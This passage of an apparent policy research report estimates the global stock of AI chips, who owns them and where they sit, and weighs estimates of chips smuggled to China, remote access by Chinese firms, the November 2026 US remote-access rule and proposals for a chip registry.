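- **Google** designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of that was for custom AI chips, and perhaps 90% of those went to Google, which makes about $12 billion. The price comes from adding up manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make and 60% of its price is profit, Google pays $12,500.
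- **Huawei** sold about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, according to a best estimate that Epoch AI put together from analysts' figures.
- **Cambricon**, a smaller Chinese designer, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. After subtracting about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, Epoch AI counts 110,000 AI chips, each with about a quarter of an H100's computing power.

Indirect estimates can be far off, as with Amazon's chips. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. They believed two data centres held 1.3 million and assumed this was about half of the total. Morgan Stanley had forecast 2025 production of 1.1 to 1.4 million, based on TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, but they judged that forecast too low. In February 2026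 Amazon disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million, so their central estimate of 2.5 million was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure.

Packaging capacity is a useful check on sales estimates because designers can't sell more chips than their suppliers can package. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the bottlenecks on production in 2025. But the check only works if the supply figures don't come from the sales estimate itself. Epoch AI also publishes a total for the memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, but it calculates this from its own sales data. Any error in the sales data would carry over into the total, so the total can't confirm them.

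Besides these six designers, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras have their own AI chips. Epoch AI thinks these chips probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on its judgement of packaging and memory supply, and partly on the argument that a large chipmaker missing from the count would have attracted attention.

### How large the total is now

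In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later figure, for sales through the end of 2025, is about 20 million.

Most of the increase probably comes from the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia and Broadcom had not yet reported all of that quarter's sales in January. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives each designer's sales for the quarter, which add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, almost 3 million of them from Nvidia. Lowering the Trainium2 count from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million would have reduced the total by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. Both totals are rounded, so the components won't add up exactly.

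The 20 million figure is almost a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued after the last quarter of 2025, designers sold another 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 42 million.

Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as many as in the last quarter of 2025, which fits the projected trend. Nvidia matters more to the total, though, and Epoch AI notes that no sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had been recorded by July. The 42 million is therefore a rough projection. Adding up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales database, updated on 24 November 2026, would give a precise total.

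### Chips traced to an owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that controls it, even if another company rents it. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, which has many customers. Nvidia regularly reports the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among companies using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

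The spending check changed the estimate for Meta. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, in a year when Meta was building AI data centres rapidly. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%. Its other estimates for that year are 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

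Together these five own about 60% of all Nvidia computing power. xAI owns at least 3%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is probably the sixth-largest owner.

About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips has no full breakdown by owner. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Some of them are building for national governments, a category Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. A few owners outside the cloud business have disclosed their figures. Tesla, for example, had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

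The five giants' share is higher when the count includes chips from every designer, because Google and Amazon own all the chips they had designed for themselves through 2025. Epoch AI estimates this share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding about 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave means that roughly 78% of the 20 million have a named owner.

Chinese companies own roughly another 6%, but Epoch AI treats them as one group. Including them would raise the share to about 84%, although nobody could use that figure to tell which company has a particular chip.

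### Checking one owner's chips: CoreWeave

CoreWeave publishes enough information to compare its chips, electrical power and revenue. It disclosed its chip counts for 2022 to 2024 in a filing before it listed its shares, and has reported its power capacity every quarter since.

| End of year | Chips in operation | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
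| 2025 | Not disclosed | 850 MW |

In 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. An H100 alone can draw 700 watts, and other equipment in the servers and network uses the rest. Epoch AI separately calculated 1,454 watts from the specifications of an H100 server, so the chip count and the power figure agree to within about 1%.

The only 2025 figure for CoreWeave is its power, which increased by 490 megawatts. Newer chips need more power, about 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, including supporting equipment. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that it took about three months to install them early in the year and about five weeks by the end. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave added about 247,000 chips, bringing the total in operation to 497,000, equivalent to about 781,000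 H100s.

Two checks on this number use CoreWeave's revenue and power. If CoreWeave had rented out its older chips at $2 an hour and its newer ones at $3, with 80% of them in use, it would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. It actually earned $5.1 billion. For power, Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a large site in Texas, has 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% below the original estimate.

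The revenue check is weaker than it looks, because 10% fewer chips rented at 11% higher prices would bring in the same revenue. The power check shares some of its assumptions with the original estimate. The 2024 comparison, for which CoreWeave disclosed both figures, is therefore the most reliable part of the exercise.

Epoch AI adds 79,000 chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed and gives a total of about 520,000 chips, but 497,000 plus 79,000 is 576,000. The 79,000 are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, CoreWeave had bought chips in advance for about 69 megawatts of new capacity. At 2,200 watts each, that is about 31,000 chips, or 78,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the total to 528,000 chips. The remaining gap of 8,000 is about the number of chips that Epoch AI assumes were left from 2022 and excludes from its estimates.

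Adding up the published numbers would overstate CoreWeave's stock by 11%. A register could prevent this by recording the number and model of chips and calculating H100-equivalents from those.

### Chips located at a known site

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced the GPU clusters dataset, the earlier of two public lists of sites. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, but the list also includes other chips, such as Google's TPUs. The researchers searched news articles for clusters, used an AI model to extract their names, and added entries from existing lists of supercomputers. They then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand. For recent years, a cluster needed the computing power of at least 1,000 H100s to qualify.

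Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that its list covered 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025. Epoch AI compared the list with estimated totals for each type of chip, for eight large companies and for China, and found that coverage varied widely.

| Part of the stock | Share on the list |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300Xs | 18% |
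| Nvidia A100s | 12% |
| Google TPUs | Less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | About 2% |
| Meta's computing power | 43% |
| Microsoft's | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud business | 10% |
| Apple's | 0% |

The list depended on what owners chose to announce. Meta had publicly described its clusters, while Google had said little about where its TPUs were. The 15% average across the eight companies therefore can't be applied to any one of them.

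Epoch AI launched a newer database in November 2025 that covers the buildings themselves. To find them, researchers start with news, company statements and local permits, and then study satellite images. Large AI data centres have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish them from warehouses.

The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power its computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. A building with 100 megawatts for B200s, at 2,080 watts each, would hold about 48,000 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents.

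Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The type of chip is also uncertain because satellite images don't show it. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from which chips the owner was buying at the time, so any error in the ownership data carries over into the inference.

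As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated coverage at 44%, with 86 sites. The database had 99 sites by late November, according to Epoch AI. Coverage rose by only about two percentage points as the database added 13 sites, probably because the world's stock of chips was also growing quickly.

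The coverage figure also offers a check on the projection of 42 million. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and the five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the other sites have a similar ratio, all 99 hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. At 46% coverage, the total in operation would be about 37 million, which is plausible if 42 million had been sold by the end of September. But the range for coverage is so wide that the total could be from 22 million to 57 million.

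The chips this method misses are probably in smaller or less visible sites. The database gives priority to the largest data centres and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no visible outdoor fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Customs records can locate many more chips, but only by country, which is useful for comparing countries but not for finding the buildings that hold the chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

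### Why the shares differ so much

| Test for a chip | Share that passes, by computing power | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI estimates its designer's sales | Probably over 90% | World stock | End of 2025 |
| Epoch AI attributes it to a named company | About 78% | Chips sold by the designers tracked | End of 2025 |
| It is in a cluster on the older list | 10–20% | World stock | Early 2025 |
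| It is at a site in the newer database | 46% (30–79%) | Chips in operation | 3 December 2026 |

Depending on the test used, Epoch AI's figures support calling the chip stock almost fully, three-quarters or less than half accounted for. In early 2025, the lowest of these shares would have been less than a fifth. A B200 at a small European cloud company passes only the first test, because Nvidia's revenue includes its price but neither its owner nor its address appears in any public estimate. A chip at xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis passes the first, second and fourth tests.

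The first share is the least demanding because a chip counts toward it if an estimate of total sales includes that chip, even if nobody could find it. The fourth share does not involve tracing individual chips either. Epoch AI estimates how many chips are in a building but has no serial numbers to identify them.

The shares also have different denominators. If four-fifths of the chips sold are in operation, as they were at the end of 2025, 46% of the chips in operation is about 37% of those sold. If chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track provided 10% of the world's computing power, the 78% of tracked computing power with a named owner would be about 70% of the world total.

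Coverage of sites has more than doubled since early 2025. Better searching may explain only part of the increase, because the two databases use different rules and companies have been putting more of their new chips in very large data centres, which are easier to find. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If companies went back to building many small sites, coverage could fall.

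### Sources of error

**Inventory.** The sales and ownership figures leave out chips that designers have made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Epoch AI cites a report that the company had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the start of 2026, which would add 3.5% to the world total. A count that began at the factory rather than at the first sale would include these chips.

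**Shipping lags.** A designer records a sale when it delivers chips to the first buyer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers can then take months to reach their owner and go into operation. Companies often don't make clear which stage they mean. When Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", it could have meant that they had arrived or that they were running. Epoch AI suggests that the ambiguity and the timing of the statement could add an error of about 10%.

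**Retired chips.** Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have retired. This can't have distorted the total much so far, because most of the stock is new. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if all of them had gone out of use, the total of 20 million would fall by only 8%. The error will grow as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age, and a register that never removed old chips would gradually overstate what chip owners could use.

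OpenAI rents almost all its chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so adding its total to theirs would count the same chips twice. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle buys the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. If a regulator asked each of these four companies how many chips it "had", all four might report the same ones.

Longer rental chains make this worse. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. The simplest solution is to count each chip once, under its owner, and to record the user and the site operator separately. The older clusters list has a new entry for each time an owner expanded a cluster by more than 20%, so adding up every entry would also count the original chips more than once.

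**Chinese-made chips.** Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 AI chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI prefers the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The choice of estimate has little effect on the world total, since Huawei's chips provided only about 5% of the computing power sold that year, but it greatly affects estimates of China's own stock. The ownership figures for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips.

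Chinese sites are also hard to count. The older clusters list covered 10–20% of the computing power that the research firm IDC estimated China had between 2020 and 2024. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the list to compare countries and treats the list's Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures, because it fears that publicity would lead owners to remove information. Outsiders therefore can't fully check those entries.

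Estimates based on satellite images depend less on what owners publish. Epoch AI used such images to estimate in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 7% as much as Colossus 2.

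## Finding chips that leave the declared supply chain

Estimates of chip ownership are based on sales, so they assign each chip to the company that bought it. If that company secretly ships the chip to China, the world total stays correct but the recorded owner and location are wrong. Government export records have a similar weakness because they mostly contain what buyers and sellers declared. A chip can also stay at its recorded location while someone in another country uses it remotely.

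### What export controls record

US rules require a licence for some exports of advanced chips, depending on the chip, the destination and the recipient. Applicants tell the Bureau of Industry and Security who the seller, buyer and declared end user are. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so in principle they apply to every later sale of a chip. But the Bureau learns of a later sale only if the seller applies for a licence or someone reports it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends requiring a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership.

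Many first sales of advanced chips left no licence record. Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy them without a licence, unless it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country such as China. The biggest alleged smuggling cases involve buyers in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau gets some information from the companies that make and package chips. In January 2025 it tightened the checks these companies must make on their customers. According to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the new rule introduced quarterly reporting for chip designers that the Bureau has authorised but not yet approved. These reports might reveal a suspicious designer, but they wouldn't show where a finished Nvidia chip goes after its first buyer.

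Suppliers also vet their customers. iNews24's *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most executives and owners are not Chinese nationals. A buyer can meet both conditions with a suitable foreign subsidiary. Sellers can also benefit from having a foreign affiliate. The US government put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its restricted list in March 2023 but left off its US affiliate, Aivres, which kept buying Nvidia chips.

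An end-use check is a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. In late 2024, according to iNews24, Bureau officials visited a site in Malaysia belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. They found advanced chips still in their boxes and took this as a sign that the chips might be bound for China. But chips could also be left in their boxes at a data centre that was waiting for power. Even when officials find nothing wrong, they learn only where the chips were that day.

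The Bureau also has little money for such visits. Its annual enforcement budget is about $55 million, while CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press.

### Adding up the alleged cases

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips that physically reached China by the end of 2025. It begins with a list of 12 cases from indictments and investigative journalism.

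| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The figures are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations; Aperia's chief executive, for example, has pleaded not guilty.

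US prosecutors accuse people at the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, and that the front company couldn't have stored or used so many.

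That last allegation is easy to test. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the buyer from press reports as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. Based on the power figures for CoreWeave's chips, the 80,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts if half were B200s and the rest H100s. A supplier could make this check before shipping by asking which building the servers were for and how much power it had.

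### From known cases to a total

The true number could be lower or higher than 282,000, because some of the chips may never have reached China and other smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI accounts for both with repeated random simulations, as Kumar and Manning did in their forecast. A single calculation with middle values shows roughly how the method works.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
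| Super Micro, counting three-quarters of the alleged amount | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, counting half of the alleged amount | 56,000 |
| Other cases, counted in full | 28,000 |
| Total | 190,000 |
| Multiplied by 80%, for inaccurate reports | 152,000 |
| Divided by 25%, the share of smuggling detected | 608,000 |

The first two rows use the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, which assume that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

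The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI's main text puts it between 10% and 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with nearly the same median. In the calculation above, a rate of 10% would give a total of 1.52 million. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the total, which would be 190,000 at a rate of 80% and 253,000 at 60%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that detection should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But investigations can stay secret for a long time. The Bureau had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public.

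The 25% is also uncertain because the calculation needs the share of smuggled computing power that has been detected, which can be very different from the share of smuggling schemes detected. Investigators might miss nine small schemes out of ten and still catch most of the computing power if they find the largest two. Because two cases make up so much of the known total, the true detection rate by computing power could be well above 25%, and the total amount smuggled correspondingly lower. But an undetected scheme the size of Super Micro's would lower the rate and raise the total.

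### Estimating from the resale market

Epoch AI also made an estimate based on sellers in China. Journalists can find these sellers because selling restricted chips is legal there and sellers need customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

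For most of the period, it assumed that each seller moved between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when US restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, increased demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion in sales in those months, including nearly $400 million by one company.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000 in total, and the estimate for all smuggled chips that year would be about 183,000. The full model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

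Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should produce the same estimate. Epoch AI combined them by averaging their simulated values, with more weight on the estimate from known cases. The result is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale estimate even though that estimate has less weight. Epoch AI explains that averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up and narrows the range. The low end of the combined range is higher than that of either estimate alone. This narrowing would be justified if the two methods were independent, but five cases appear in the evidence for both, and the chips in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Super Micro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the combined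 range.

The 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If ownership estimates wrongly counted all of them as belonging to named companies, the share of the world's computing power with a correctly named owner would fall from 78% to about 75%, or to 70% at the top of the range.

The effect is much larger for China. Its companies had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's total, or more than half at the top of the range.

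### How far other estimates agree

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% ranges in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
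| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows start from the same 140,000 chips. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are weaker than H100s, and Epoch AI adjusted the number for this. ChinaTalk counted every chip as equal to an H100.

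Much of the remaining difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates also comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips but 47% more computing power, because it assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its range for sellers in 2024 and most of its sales volumes from the same CNAS model. Both of the later estimates also rely on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report. The Super Micro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. The agreement between the estimates mostly shows that similar methods applied to the same press reports give similar answers.

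US officials estimated a much lower number, about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers arrived in two months of 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's figures, those servers alone would have held about 16,000 chips.

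More recently, according to Grunewald, The Information cited two people who said that one network of Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than the total for all 12 of Epoch AI's cases, although some of the same chips may be counted in both.

Other public records reveal individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the alleged Super Micro total. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for servers worth $92 million. Such records are good leads for investigators, but they can't be used to estimate total smuggling because nobody knows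 what fraction of it leaves records like these.

### Megaspeed: comparing imports with a physical count

In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia compared the number of AI chips Megaspeed should have had with the number physically present. This is the largest public example of a stock check on AI chips.

| Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| At least 136,000 chips imported from 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
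| About 86,000 found | Nvidia's visits to data centres, where it listed servers and racks equivalent to that many chips |
| About 50,000 not found | Subtraction |
| "Substantially" all identified | A later statement by Nvidia, without a number |

*Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a Crypto News Navigator article that repeats Bloomberg's findings, attributes the import figure to customs data compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. Nvidia had found about 63% of the imported chips. The other 37% were unaccounted for, but not necessarily smuggled. Customs records count a chip when it enters the country, so chips waiting in a warehouse would be in the import figure but missing from Nvidia's count.

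The published details are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived and over 60,000 were missing, more than the entire shortfall. The phrase might refer to value instead, or the visits might have come before the last deliveries. Separate totals for each chip model, with a date for each count, would have resolved the discrepancy.

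The dates of the imports are also uncertain. Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion covers almost three years. iNews24 reports the same amount for what Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought from Aivres in the year starting December 2024.

Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. This could well be true, since uninstalled chips would be in warehouses, but Grunewald points out that Nvidia hasn't said how many it found there. He also cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sold to Megaspeed and would face harder questions if the chips were gone.

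Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry is trying to find out whether any chips that entered the country left it legally, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

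For now, the public evidence supports a found share between 63% and nearly 100%. This uncertainty also affects the national totals. In the rough calculation above, the smuggling estimate is about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China and 780,000 if all 50,000 did. Epoch AI published its estimate before Nvidia's later statement became public, but its range for Megaspeed already included zero.

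The case also shows the limits of a supplier's own blacklist. US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found later imports worth $787 million. Server makers and resellers may still supply a company that a chip designer refuses to sell to. A record of only Nvidia's first sales would list those chips under a server maker, not Megaspeed.

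### Chips that stay put and serve someone else

Megaspeed's acknowledged business was renting chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that such rentals were allowed because the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

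An inspector who counted every chip in a data centre accessed remotely would find nothing wrong. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its smuggling estimate, so any account needs to count smuggled chips and remotely accessed chips separately.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It added up ranges for known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Few of the known projects have confirmed chip counts, and the most uncertain is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked four large American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say.

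ChinaTalk adds legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled chips to estimate that 2.8 million H100-equivalents are available to China. A colleague separately estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI models and got nearly the same figure. This agreement makes the total more credible but not its parts, because an overestimate of remote access could cancel out an underestimate of smuggling. Smuggled and remotely used chips make up about 52% of ChinaTalk's total. In November 2026, Grunewald put the share at almost half.

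ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use most of this remote capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other. A developer in Beijing using chips in Johor would only get progress reports a fraction of a second later. Estimates of unlisted Chinese training runs should therefore include rented chips abroad in the developer's compute budget.

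### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government has narrowed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects comments. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

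The owner or operator of a data centre abroad also needs a licence if the centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain one, or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

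At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could complete a training run of about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. If everyone obeyed the rule, a Chinese company could hardly carry out a run of that size in a foreign data centre without someone applying for a licence.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share work. A customer could rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected providers without triggering it, though splitting a single large run this way would be awkward. The rule also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, including who ultimately owns them. The rule is aimed at data centres overseas, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to fall outside it.

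A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five.

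Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this second licence, as long as the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the transaction. The licences and reports should give the Bureau a record of most new advanced chips that legally enter the five countries. It had no such record when Megaspeed was buying chips. The licences and reports will provide much less information about chips that arrived earlier.

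The licence applications due by February could provide the first official evidence of the scale of remote access. If the Bureau published the total computing power they cover, without naming customers, researchers could compare it with ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A total far below that range would mean either that the estimate was too high or that many data centres had not applied.

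## Registering chips and checking the register

An export licence covers one transaction, so it gives officials little idea of where a chip is years later, after it has changed owners several times. A chip registry would track each chip from manufacture to retirement. Inspectors could then compare the record with the chips physically present, as Nvidia tried to do for Megaspeed.

The idea of registering chips dates from 2023. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed inspecting random samples of chips to check what they had trained, and monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of unlisted chips. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, recommended a registry as a measure against smuggling and credited Tim Fist with much of the thinking. Fist and Grunewald's paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, came out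 the same month. In 2025 CNAS published a leaner version by Fist and Grunewald, with draft legal text. They say the Bureau of Industry and Security could adopt it without a new law or a bigger budget.

### What the register would contain

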